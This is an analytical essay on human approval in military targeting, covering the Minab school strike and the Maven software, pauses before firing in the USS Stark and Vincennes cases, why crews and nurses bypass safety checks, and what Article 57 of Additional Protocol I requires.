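United Nations investigators reached a harsher conclusion in September 2026. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they found the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they concluded that the United States had not adequately verified the intelligence it acted on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. They also found that it attacked although it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object, and that this amounted to a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

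The two accounts of the intelligence differ, but an outdated label and a report of a commander's presence could both have played a part. Periodic review of the database could correct an old label, whereas a report about one person's whereabouts may need confirmation shortly before launch. The UN finding of recklessness also fits poorly into the division between slips, mistakes and unauthorised acts, because it describes people who knew they might be wrong and went ahead.

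AI's role remains unsettled. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry named over-reliance on Maven as one cause among several. Other outlets have repeated this, but they rely on the same interviews and so don't independently confirm it. In October 2026, people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon intended to hold the full report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion.

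It is also unclear whether a commander considered the school alone or as one line on a list. Approving it separately would not have been enough by itself, because a person given the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" and an old image could have studied both for an hour and still approved the attack. A recent, clear image could have exposed the error in seconds. The compressed schedule mattered mainly because it left less opportunity to get one.

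Palantir has since added a feature that checks the intelligence behind a target for contradictions that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told reporters that the feature has already caught some anomalies. Software can apply this check to all 5,000 nominations, while any human reviewer would tire. But it can compare only the records it has access to, and in Minab the most useful note was in another system.

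### The case for approving targets in advance

For fixed targets, approval in advance can allow a much longer review than approval at the moment of attack, when a drone crew might have two minutes and one video feed. Ten specialists working eight-hour days for two working weeks have 800 hours, or four hours for each of 200 sites. They can compare old and new images, look up who owns a building and ask someone who knows the town.

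Reviewing targets as a list can also make decisions more consistent. A team that judges 200 sites against the same written criteria can notice that it accepted one warehouse and refused another just like it. Separate crews on separate nights would not see both cases, and their standards might shift with fatigue or their unit's recent losses.

Some questions about an attack can be answered only by considering all the targets together. Summers (2026) explains in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that in British practice, a legal adviser considers whether an attack would comply with international law, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or lead local people to stop cooperating with an army. Destroying one bridge may be reasonable when destroying all six would cut a city off from food.

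Asking a stressed person to approve each target separately at the last moment does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

These advantages depend on whether staff use the time. Planners had a list before the attack on Iran, but officials say they finalised it in a hurry, with software doing in minutes what used to take people hours. Grouping targets does not add review time either. If a commander has one day to approve 1,000 targets, grouping them into 100 lists of ten allows more than 14 minutes per list, which is still only 86 seconds per target.

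Summers argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current model of human oversight while using AI at full speed, so they should redesign it. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements should remain human. That would be more useful than a general promise that a human decides, because a person can keep that promise by signing a list of 1,000 targets without judging any of them individually.

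### What an approver of many targets may miss

Target information goes out of date at different speeds. A list of vehicles or people can be useless within hours, while buildings change more slowly. Suppose that 2 per cent of the buildings in a target database change their use each year. After a month, fewer than two records in 1,000 will be wrong for this reason. After seven years, about 132 will be. A commander who sees 1,000 undated labels cannot tell which are a month old and which are seven years old.

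Approving targets together can also distort the judgement about civilian harm. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A list might contain nine remote depots, each with one expected civilian death, and a small command post in a block of flats, with thirty. The total is 39, or about four per target. A commander who sees only the total might accept it, even though they would have refused the strike on the command post alone. A later section covers the legal rule on treating separate objectives as one.

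Approving a list may also make the approver feel less responsible. The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, has argued that a weapon's interface can act as what she calls a moral buffer. When a screen presents an attack as data work, operators can more easily detach themselves from the people they may kill and treat the decision as the computer's. By this reasoning, an operator who clicks "accept" beside a target number would feel more detached than one who presses a release button while watching a truck, and an operator who approves fifty numbers with a single click would feel more detached still.

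An Israeli intelligence officer quoted in the Lavender reports said that the system "made it easier" to carry out large numbers of strikes. That fits Cummings's argument, but one officer's recollection cannot show that he approved attacks he would otherwise have refused. To test this, researchers could plant the same wrong targets in two exercises, show one group of officers a table of names and the other current images and the expected number of deaths, and compare how many each group refused. The images would give the second group more information as well as less distance, so the test would need a third group that received the same facts as text.

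Seeing people up close doesn't prevent every error that distance might encourage. The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul watched people on video for hours and still misread what they saw. Reducing moral distance might make an officer more reluctant to approve a doubtful target, but it would have little effect on an officer who has no doubts about the target.

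## What does added delay cost in combat?

The harm a pause does depends on how soon the target may disappear and on who is in danger during the wait. A five-minute pause does almost no harm when a team has four hours to study each building on a list, but it is too long for a ship's crew with four minutes before a missile hits them.

### How long each kind of engagement lasts

Defence against missiles leaves the least time. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile is 3 metres above it, the radar can first detect the missile at about 4.12 × (√20 + √3), or 25.6 kilometres. The missile then arrives in 85 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 32 seconds at 800 metres per second. A ten-second pause uses up between an eighth and a third of that time, and the ship's own weapon still needs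 time to reach the missile.

Small drones are slower, but crews may not see them until they are near. Suppose a crew spot ten drones a kilometre away, approaching together at 30 metres per second. In the 33 seconds before the drones arrive, an operator who takes three seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at all ten. Adding a ten-second pause before each approval cuts that to two.

Armed forces usually solve this by having a person decide earlier. Summers notes that automated air defences can complete an engagement without a person, but only within narrow limits that a person set beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues add that commanders can control the surroundings as well as the weapon, for example by using it only where there are no civilians. Safeguards such as confirmation steps can then slow the decision to switch the system on without slowing any shot.

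A ship has only minutes to respond to an approaching aircraft. In the attack on the frigate USS Stark, about eight minutes passed between the crew's first radar contact and the first missile's impact, according to a 1987 inquiry released by the US Navy (2018). The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives seven minutes and eight seconds for the airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down. The airliner was flying at a little over six nautical miles a minute, so a ten-second pause would have let it come about one nautical mile closer.

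The time available to strike ground targets varies much more. In Trabucco's hypothetical case, the drone had fifteen seconds before the vehicle reached a residential area, but the crew who followed the white Corolla in Kabul had eight hours. A target is fleeting only if the crew will lose sight of it, it will soon be among civilians, or it is about to fire.

| Engagement | Time available | Ten-second pause | Five-minute pause |
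|---|---|---|---|
| Ship against a sea-skimming missile | 32 to 85 seconds, in the worked example | Costly, and fatal near the end | Fatal |
| Ship against an approaching aircraft | Seven to eight minutes, in the US Navy and US Department of Defense inquiries | Usually bearable | Fatal if the aircraft is hostile |
| Air support for troops under fire | 21 minutes for the bomber's four passes in the Gaza Valley | Close to free | Costly if the enemy's fire is accurate |
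| Moving ground target | Fifteen seconds in Trabucco's invented case, eight hours in Kabul | Can lose the target | Loses it, unless an aircraft can follow |
| Planned strike on a building | Days or weeks | Free | Free, unless it delays a fixed launch time |

### Two warships in the Persian Gulf

The Stark and the Vincennes had almost the same amount of time, and their crews made opposite errors.

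| | USS Stark, 17 May 1987 | USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| What the crew believed | An Iraqi jet would fly past | An Iranian F-14 fighter was about to attack |
| What was happening | The jet was attacking the ship | An airliner was climbing along its normal route |
| Evidence against the belief | The jet's turn towards the ship | The aircraft's altitude on the crew's own consoles |
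| What the crew fired | Nothing | Two missiles |
| Deaths | 37 sailors | 290 people on the airliner |

In 1987 Iraq was attacking ships that carried Iranian oil. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that an American radar aircraft warned the Stark of an approaching Iraqi Mirage at 20:00, more than an hour before the attack. At 20:15 the captain told the tactical action officer, who ran the ship's operations room, to watch it closely.

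At about 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning. The officer answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, but nobody in the operations room noticed at first. At about 21:07 the pilot launched the first of two Exocet missiles. The officer saw the turn at about the same time, ordered the warnings and told a colleague to call the captain, who did not answer.

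The ship was not ready for the rest of the engagement. Nobody was operating the weapons control console, and the second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, had to give up its chair to an ensign. A sailor needed about 45 seconds to go outside and arm the decoy launchers. The operator of the gun that was the ship's last defense had left for the toilet before 21:00, and the gun stayed on standby throughout. The first missile hit at about 21:09 and the second less than half a minute later.

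The Stark's crew lost time because the officer thought the jet was harmless, not because a rule made them wait. Under US Navy orders, captains had the right to defend their ships and were told not to expect to absorb a first attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the inquiry, concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used its weapons properly.

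The radio warning he put off would also have hurt nobody, and neither would calling the captain, staffing a console or arming the decoys. Doing these things at 21:03 would have left the crew about four minutes before the first launch, though it is unclear whether the pilot would have heeded a warning. A delay built into the firing control need not slow any of these steps, and a crew that prepares early has time for a longer pause before firing.

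The Vincennes crew were busier, as they were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots so that the other could fire.

About three minutes after take-off, an operator reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The US Department of Defense thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, but could not verify its source. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment was still checking for transponders around the airport. Other crew members then labelled the airliner an F-14 on the ship's large displays.

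Captain Rogers, who commanded the ship, told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. His superior agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. The superior had no live data from the Vincennes and could not verify what he heard, so he relied on the same false belief as the captain.

An officer in the operations room called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, the captain held fire and ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at it, while the ship kept sending warnings. These steps did not establish whether it was an airliner, because its pilot probably was not listening to the emergency frequency. His silence looked hostile but was weak evidence of hostility, like the missing strobes in the Gaza Valley.

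The captain waited about a minute and a half, and the delay made things worse. In the last minute, an operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's data tapes show it climbing the whole time. Medical officers who advised the inquiry thought the operator might have been unconsciously fitting what he saw to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air warfare officer passed the reports on without checking his own console, which showed the correct altitude.

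Two commanders who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have been decisive, given the other uncertainties and the very short time left. Both thought the captain had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. In the inquiry, the American military was judging its own officers, and it had neither the airliner's flight recorder nor its wreckage.

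Crowe still recommended that a senior air-defence officer confirm important reports, particularly any that changed the picture just as the captain was about to fire. This check would take a few seconds and, unlike the wait at 20 miles, would require someone to look at a particular piece of evidence. The ship's other confirmation steps did not help because they confirmed only that the captain meant to fire. The missile supervisor asked for and received spoken confirmation of the order, another button authorised the launch, and the captain turned a key.

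The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly decided that the same aircraft was not a threat. His reasons included the absence of radar signals from it, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and a flight path that would not bring the aircraft close to his ship.

The inquiry's evidence doesn't quite support Kahn and colleagues' statement that the combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system, could not identify types of aircraft, and that people had to do that. The system did have a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but military aircraft can send such codes too.

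After the attack on the Stark, the United States revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The US Department of Defense lists the memory of the Stark among the reasons Captain Rogers of the Vincennes fired. Making captains readier to fire lowers the chance of another Stark but raises the chance of another Vincennes. Better information can reduce both risks, but on both ships the crew already had better information than the officers in charge were using.

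### When jamming cuts the link

People who want weapons to attack without a final approval often point to Ukraine, where both armies jam the radio links between small attack drones and their operators. A drone's link tends to weaken as it dives, because hills, trees and buildings get in the way, and the jammer may be beside the target. The operator therefore loses the picture just when it would be clearest. If the drone needs approval at that moment, the attack fails.

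Delay is a strong argument against requiring approval in the last seconds before impact, but a much weaker one against requiring approval at all. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link to the operator 500 metres from a truck and flies the last 20 seconds alone. A person has approved the target if the operator chose that truck before the link failed and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, but not if the software picks a new target afterwards. Even when the operator chose the truck, they can no longer abort the strike, which matters if a child walks up to it in those 20 seconds.

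Both armies also keep the link by flying drones that trail an optical fibre, which a radio jammer cannot affect, though the fibre limits range and can snag. Commanders can decide in advance what a drone should do if it loses contact. Aborting an attack matters little if the drone is cheap and another can follow it, but people could die if the target is a launcher about to fire.

In her essay for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco suggests that people exercise more of their judgement when choosing where to use an autonomous weapon. She says the risk to civilians is lower in most of the sea and on uninhabited land. This would ease the jamming problem, because planners choose the area before the drone takes off. But there can be heavy civilian air traffic over the sea. In 1988, 18 commercial air routes crossed the Persian Gulf and covered at least half of its navigable waters, and more than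 1,700 airline flights a week passed through one control centre there.

### Does the faster side win?

According to Summers, a common argument for using AI in targeting is that more automation brings more speed and scale, and therefore a better chance of victory. The argument depends on quicker decisions producing more successful attacks.

Delay often matters in a duel. The Mirage pilot who attacked USS Stark in 1987 fired before the ship's crew had decided what he was doing. Artillery crews who take too long to answer enemy guns may find that the guns have moved, or may come under fire themselves.

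In a long campaign against many targets, people must find, verify, approve and hit each target and then assess the result, and the slowest of these stages limits the number of attacks. Quicker approval does not increase that number if weapons are scarce. In the winter of 2023–24, Ukrainian gunners were short of shells and did not fire at some targets their drones had found. In the Iran war, the public figures are consistent with Maven processing several times as many targets as American forces attacked.

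Verification can also be the slowest stage. The US Department of Defense observed after the Vincennes case that naval weapons could reach farther than sensors could evaluate, and could often react faster. The ship's missiles were ready long before anyone knew what the aircraft was. In the Minab case, too, planners lacked a recent image of the school, and faster approval would not have given them one.

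Assessing the results of an attack is slow for similar reasons. The Vincennes reported at 07:19 that it had shot down an F-14, and eight minutes later the regional headquarters confirmed the kill. At 14:45, nearly eight hours after the missiles hit, the headquarters still reported a probable F-14, though it now noted that an airliner was overdue. A force that doesn't know what it has hit can waste weapons on a destroyed target or leave a working one alone. Deciding faster only adds to the number of attacks waiting to be assessed.

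A short pause before each attack also barely changes the number of fixed targets a force can attack. Suppose a force attacks 1,000 a day and adds a five-minute wait before each. Each attack happens five minutes later, but the waits can overlap, so on average only three or four targets are waiting at any moment (1,000 × 5 / 1,440). The force needs staff if someone is to use that time. Giving each target five minutes of attention takes about 83 hours of work a day, or a little over ten people on eight-hour shifts.

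Nobody appears to have published figures on how often each stage delays attacks in a modern campaign. The cases here suggest that speed matters most against targets that can move or shoot back, and that verification or ammunition often matters more than speed against targets that cannot. Requiring the same pause for both kinds of target, or removing it for both, is therefore probably a mistake for one of them.

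### When a pause pays

Whether a pause is worth having depends on how often it prevents a wrong attack and how often it loses a valid target. The delay per error caught, used in earlier sections, counts only time. A fuller rule compares the harm on each side. A pause pays when

*p* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *l* × *V* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the target is wrong, *c* is the chance that the pause catches the error, and *H* is the harm of a wrong attack. The chance that the pause loses a valid target is *l*, that target's value is *V*, and the added risk to one's own side during the wait is *R*.

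For illustration, suppose that one target in twenty is wrong, the pause catches 30 per cent of these errors but loses one valid target in ten, and a wrong attack does ten times as much harm as a valid attack does good. If a valid attack is worth *V*, preventing wrong attacks gains an average of 0.05 × 0.3 × 10*V*, or 0.15*V*, per target. Missing valid targets loses 0.95 × 0.1 × *V*, or 0.095*V*. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the added risk to one's own side is below 0.055*V* per target.

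The result depends heavily on *c*. With the other numbers unchanged, the pause is worthwhile only if it catches more than 19 per cent of errors. If it caught 16 per cent, about the fall in wrong approvals that Buçinca and colleagues measured, the gain would be 0.08*V*, slightly less than the loss. If habit cut *c* to 2 per cent, the gain would be 0.01*V*, less than an eighth of the loss.

The chance of losing a target grows with the length of the pause. If valid targets stay available for an average of *T* seconds and are equally likely to disappear at any moment, a pause of *t* seconds loses a fraction 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*) of them. The gain in the example is still 0.15*V*, and the table shows the loss to compare with it.

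| Average time a target stays available | Loss from a ten-second pause | Loss from a five-minute pause |
|---|---|---|
| 95 seconds | 0.095*V* | 0.91*V* |
| One hour | 0.003*V* | 0.076*V* |
| One day | 0.0001*V* | 0.003*V* |

A five-minute pause is therefore worthwhile for a target that stays for about an hour, but makes no sense for one that stays for a minute and a half. The table understates the benefit of longer pauses for targets that stay, because five minutes is long enough to request a new image, which should catch more errors than a ten-second pause would. It also counts every target that escapes as permanently lost, although crews find some of them again.

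The same rule applies to requiring approval where the enemy is jamming. If in half of all attacks the link fails before the operator can answer, *l* is 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.475*V*. A final approval would then be worthwhile only if a wrong attack were more than about 32 times as bad as a valid one is good. That could be true for a truck in a crowded market, but is unlikely to be true for one in an empty field.

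For troops under fire, *R* can be the largest term. Suppose each minute of waiting brings a 1 per cent chance that the enemy kills one of them, and that a wrong bomb would kill six friendly soldiers, as happened in the Gaza Valley. Five minutes of waiting then leads to about 0.05 deaths on average. If the pause catches 30 per cent of errors, it prevents an average of 1.8 × *p* deaths, where *p* is the chance of error. The pause therefore saves more lives than it loses when *p* is above about 3 per cent.

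A warship's captain faces the same choice with higher stakes. In the two Gulf cases, a wrong shot killed 290 people and a missed attacker killed 37. If those figures are typical and every life counts equally, a short check that catches 30 per cent of errors but gives a real attacker a 10 per cent chance of hitting the ship saves lives on average when the chance that the aircraft is an airliner exceeds about 4 per cent. If the check gives the attacker a 50 per cent chance of hitting the ship, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Few captains would count the lives equally, since they have a duty to protect their crews, and a missile could kill far more than 37 people.

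The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the chance that the identification is wrong, because the people about to fire are poorly placed to judge it. The captain of the Vincennes and the bomber's crew in the Gaza Valley were nearly certain of their targets. Anyone who puts *p* close to zero will conclude from this rule that no pause is worth having, even when one is needed most. Commanders would do better to estimate *p* from how often similar identifications have been wrong, and to set the length of the pause, before the crew have a target.

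## Why do military crews bypass release safeguards?

Crews tend to bypass a safeguard when it blocks the task in front of them, comes up too often, or guards against something none of them has ever seen. If nothing goes wrong, they do it again, colleagues copy them, and new arrivals learn the shortened procedure as the normal one.

### What stops nurses from checking

The best measurements of why people skip required checks come from hospitals. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies, ten of which examined why nurses skip or shorten a required double check. In a 2012 survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85 per cent called interruptions a barrier, 83 per cent blamed staff shortages and heavy workload, and 65 per cent said there was sometimes no second nurse to ask.

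Observers have seen the same pattern that those opinions describe. In an Australian study, 12 newly qualified nurses double-checked designated drugs 97 per cent of the time in the medication room, where colleagues had already gathered, and 80 per cent of the time at the bedside, where someone had to make a special trip.

Training failed to stop nurses skipping a two-person check in a Malaysian neonatal unit. In 2005 observers secretly watched nurses give 188 doses, and a second nurse checked the calculation for 79.3 per cent of them. The hospital then gave lectures, put up posters, gave the nurses feedback and introduced a written procedure. A year later, a second nurse checked the calculation for 4.7 per cent of 169 doses. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to the lack of a free second nurse and to nurses' reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. Several other steps improved, so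 the training had probably reached the nurses, but it could not make a second nurse available. The study had no comparison ward, so other changes during the year may have contributed to the fall.

An American children's hospital had the opposite result with a check on infusion pumps, the machines that feed drugs into a vein at a set rate. Staff went from never having a second person verify the pump's settings to doing so 90 per cent of the time. The hospital got there through 24 rounds of small changes, which included dropping a sticker that staff disliked and moving the check into a pause the team already took before each procedure. Staff caught four programming errors, and managers told them so. More than 90 per cent of cases started without delay. This study had no comparison group either, but it suggests that people keep up a check that takes little effort and that they have seen work.

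Nurses also skip checks because they judge the risk to be low. Dutch nurses told interviewers that they weighed up each dose informally, asking for a second check more often when the drug was dangerous or the calculation hard, and less often when they knew the drug well. This is a sensible way to use colleagues' limited time, but it depends on the nurse being right about what she is holding. If she picks up the wrong vial and thinks it is a drug she gives every day, she will see no need for a check.

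The habit of skipping checks also spreads through a ward. In focus groups at an Australian children's hospital, nurses described wards where skipping the identity check was normal, especially for patients they knew. Newly qualified nurses were less likely to double-check when senior nurses didn't.

### Six nuclear warheads that nobody missed

On 30 August 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Everyone who handled the missiles at Minot thought they carried no nuclear warheads. The fullest public account is the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of Pentagon advisers under Larry Welch, a retired general who had led the Air Force.

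The Air Force was moving missiles to Barksdale after taking out their warheads. The missiles travelled in sets of six on frames called pylons, and the bomber carried one pylon under each wing. Staff at Minot chose two pylons for the flight, then replaced one with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the internal work documents that crews used every day, which still listed the original pair. The crews collected the pylon that was no longer due to go, whose missiles still had their warheads.

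Four groups should each have verified what the missiles contained.

| Group | What the procedure required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, who open the storage building | Verify every weapon in the building before any other work starts, which takes about 45 minutes | Did not verify properly, while others were already hitching the trailer to the tow vehicle |
| Convoy crew, who tow the missiles | Verify the payloads before moving them | Did not follow the procedure |
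| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payloads before accepting them | Did not follow the procedure |
| Aircrew | Verify every missile on both pylons | Inspected only the pylon with the unarmed missiles |

The detail about the aircrew comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008). After landing, the aircraft sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew came for the missiles, followed the procedure and found the warheads. By then, six nuclear weapons had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone noticing.

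These were transport checks, not controls on firing, but they also relied on several people verifying a weapon in turn. The Defense Science Board found that crews had weakened them over the years. To save time, crews had begun to overlap the 45-minute check with the next job. Minot had once marked pylons of unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones around them, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Since the marks identified the unarmed missiles, the only visible warning on the armed pylon would have been the absence of that sheet. The Air Force had also stopped requiring crews to check serial numbers and sign a document each time bomber weapons changed hands, although it kept that rule for the warheads of land-based missiles.

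Some of the other crews the panel interviewed did not think "verify" required them to look at the missile. The checklist was the same for live warheads and dummies, but people who believed they were handling dummies apparently saw little reason to follow it. They let that belief determine how carefully they checked, although the check was meant to test it.

Crews are impatient partly because they spend so much time checking for each error they catch. Suppose that one load in 1,000 contains a live warhead by mistake and that a 45-minute check always finds it. Crews would then spend 750 hours checking for each warhead they found. The check would be worth that time, given the consequences of losing track of a nuclear weapon, but most crews would spend 45 minutes on every load and never find a warhead in their careers.

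Many B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers had come to treat moving nuclear weapons as an exercise, and the wider organisation gave them little reason to think otherwise. Crews and handlers estimated that they spent 5 to 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. One experienced aircraft commander told a panel, "The nuclear mission is all about procedures; the conventional mission is about operational results."

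Minot had passed all its earlier inspections, as a senator pointed out at a hearing in February 2008. Some of those inspections required the base to prepare only one aircraft. Crews can usually carry out every step when they know inspectors are watching, so an announced inspection shows whether they can follow a procedure but gives little evidence of whether they routinely do.

Afterwards the Air Force temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties, reassigned three colonels, and withdrew the bomb wing's nuclear certification until it passed a new inspection in March 2008. It also banned crews from storing nuclear and conventional weapons in the same building. The storage ban may have done more than the punishments, because a crew cannot mistakenly collect a nuclear-armed missile from a building that stores only conventional weapons.

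### The disputed code on the Minuteman missiles

At Minot the crews developed the shortcuts themselves, but a headquarters can also neutralise a safeguard. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, had coded locks put on the Minuteman missiles so that no crew could launch without authority. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, quietly set every lock to eight zeros and that the crews all knew the code. When Blair told McNamara, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

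According to Blair, Strategic Air Command worried much less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock that might block a genuine order in wartime. If so, the lock's users rejected it because it threatened to get in the way of their job, as a double check does on a ward with no second nurse.

The Air Force denies that anyone ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. It said so when Congress asked after press reports of such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

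Blair (2015) cites a 1973 Air Force technical manual that gives all zeros as the normal code setting, and he says the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering any other code. He also quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would need a code from outside.

That history is good evidence that crews had what they needed to unlock the missiles until 1977, but it does not show what the digits were. The evidence for the zeros is the manual, which describes normal conditions, and Blair's memory that the setting stayed the same during a launch drill. The dispute may partly be about wording, since an official could regard a setting that never changed as no code at all. But Blair names his documents, and the public part of the denial does not explain them. Today the codes come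 from the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

### Sleeping on duty, and exams that demanded perfection

Because every crew knew the code, protection against an unauthorised launch depended largely on the requirement for two alert officers. Blair says that crews also broke this rule by sleeping on duty, and that the Air Force tolerated it. Craig Manson, a former officer quoted in the National Park Service's history of the missile sites, *Minuteman Missle*, found the old schedule draining. Crews alternated eight hours underground with eight hours upstairs during a forty-hour tour. He confirms that officers were not supposed to sleep underground, but not that they did.

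The same 1977 programme dealt with both problems. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Each crew would then be on duty more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep. To compensate for having only one officer awake, it moved the unlocking code out of the crew's reach. In July of that year crews also changed to a single 24-hour shift. The Air Force had in effect replaced a requirement that tired people could not reliably meet with a technical barrier.

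A later scandal involved the exams the Air Force uses to decide whether an officer is fit to serve under the two-person rule. In 2014 investigators found that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly certification exams. The investigation began with 34 officers, and the Air Force eventually decertified 92, according to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*. The Stimson Center's *What the Air Force can learn from the nuclear cheating scandal* reports that Malmstrom had 150 missiles, about a third of the American land-based force.

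The officers do not seem to have needed to cheat to pass. They averaged 95.5 per cent when they retook the tests under close supervision, according to the Council for Livable World's *Cheating Scandals*, which also quotes a former officer saying that people cheated to get perfect scores because promotion depended on them. If everybody scores 100, a commander cannot tell who is weak on which procedure. The two-person rule needs a second officer who can spot the first one's error, and commanders could no longer tell from these results whether a crew had such an officer.

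### Missing people and missing steps in conventional strikes

The reasons nurses gave for skipping checks also appear in the conventional strikes described earlier. Japanese nurses, in a survey of more than 1,000, and military staff in the Gaza Valley strike left out steps when they thought a situation was urgent. Short staffing was a factor both on the Malaysian ward and in the strike on the school in Minab, where staff cuts had left almost nobody to review targets for civilian harm. A commander who asks why staff skipped a check should therefore first find out whether anybody was there to do it.

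### Recklessness or bad design

Under the 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction covering the two-person rule, service members who disobey its mandatory parts commit an offence under military law. Zhao and colleagues recommend what hospitals call a just culture, in which staff and managers are both accountable but the organisation treats errors mainly as a chance to learn. Neither approach gives commanders a way to decide which bypasses deserve punishment.

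The explanation for a bypass depends largely on whether the person could have complied. A nurse can't get a second check when no colleague is free, and a crew can't read prompts that appear too fast. The check was possible at Minot, since the crew at Barksdale did it on the same missiles and found the warheads.

A commander should also find out how many other people bypass the same safeguard. If one technician skips a check that everyone else does, the cause is probably the technician. Several crews at Minot had adopted the overlapping work, and others shared the confusion over "verify", so replacing the people on duty that day would have left the cause in place. The officer who inspected only one of the two pylons is harder to excuse, because the officer presumably knew about the other one.

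Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. The Minot crews were careless, but they thought the missiles were harmless. The exam cheats came much closer to recklessness because they knew they were breaking the rules, hid it and stood to gain promotion, even if an exam system that rewarded only perfection gave them all the same motive. If Blair is right about the codes, Strategic Air Command's choice was worse than either. Its leaders knew what the lock was for, and they could have told McNamara openly that it endangered a wartime launch, so that he could order a better lock or accept the risk himself.

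Commanders can learn about badly designed safeguards only if crews report their shortcuts. The Air Force's instruction requires members of a two-person team to report deviations immediately, but a technician who reports their own shortcut may be confessing to an offence. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reported incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, from mechanical faults to deliberate breaches of safety rules. He takes it as evidence of poor safety, but it could equally mean that crews had become more willing to report after the Minot flight.

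## Do laws or military rules require a pause, a second person or separate approvals?

International law requires attackers to find out certain things and weigh them before an attack, but it leaves the procedure to each armed force. It does not require a minimum delay, a minimum number of people who must agree, or a separate approval for each target. Some forces have stricter rules, such as the American requirement for two officers to launch a Minuteman missile. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have been debating whether weapons that choose their own targets need stricter rules.

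### What attackers must find out and weigh

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to all sides, whoever started the war. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take feasible precautions to keep harm to civilians low. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

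Britain and several other states take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A crew that can safely circle above a truck for an hour therefore has to check more than a crew with fifteen seconds. In effect, the law requires a pause when waiting would do little harm and would help to verify the target, but it does not specify how long.

A mistaken strike can be lawful even if the attackers had time to verify the target. The Air Force's inspector general found no violation of law in the Kabul strike, which followed hours of surveillance. United Nations investigators, however, faulted the United States for inadequate verification in Minab.

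The duty to cancel an attack depends on someone noticing a problem. Article 57 does not expressly require every weapon to be recallable, or someone to watch until impact. If a drone crew see that the truck they are attacking is carrying farm workers, and they can still steer the missile aside, they must do so. A ship's crew may have no way to see where their cruise missile is heading. A consent step just before release gives people a last chance to notice a problem, but leaving it out does not in itself break the rule.

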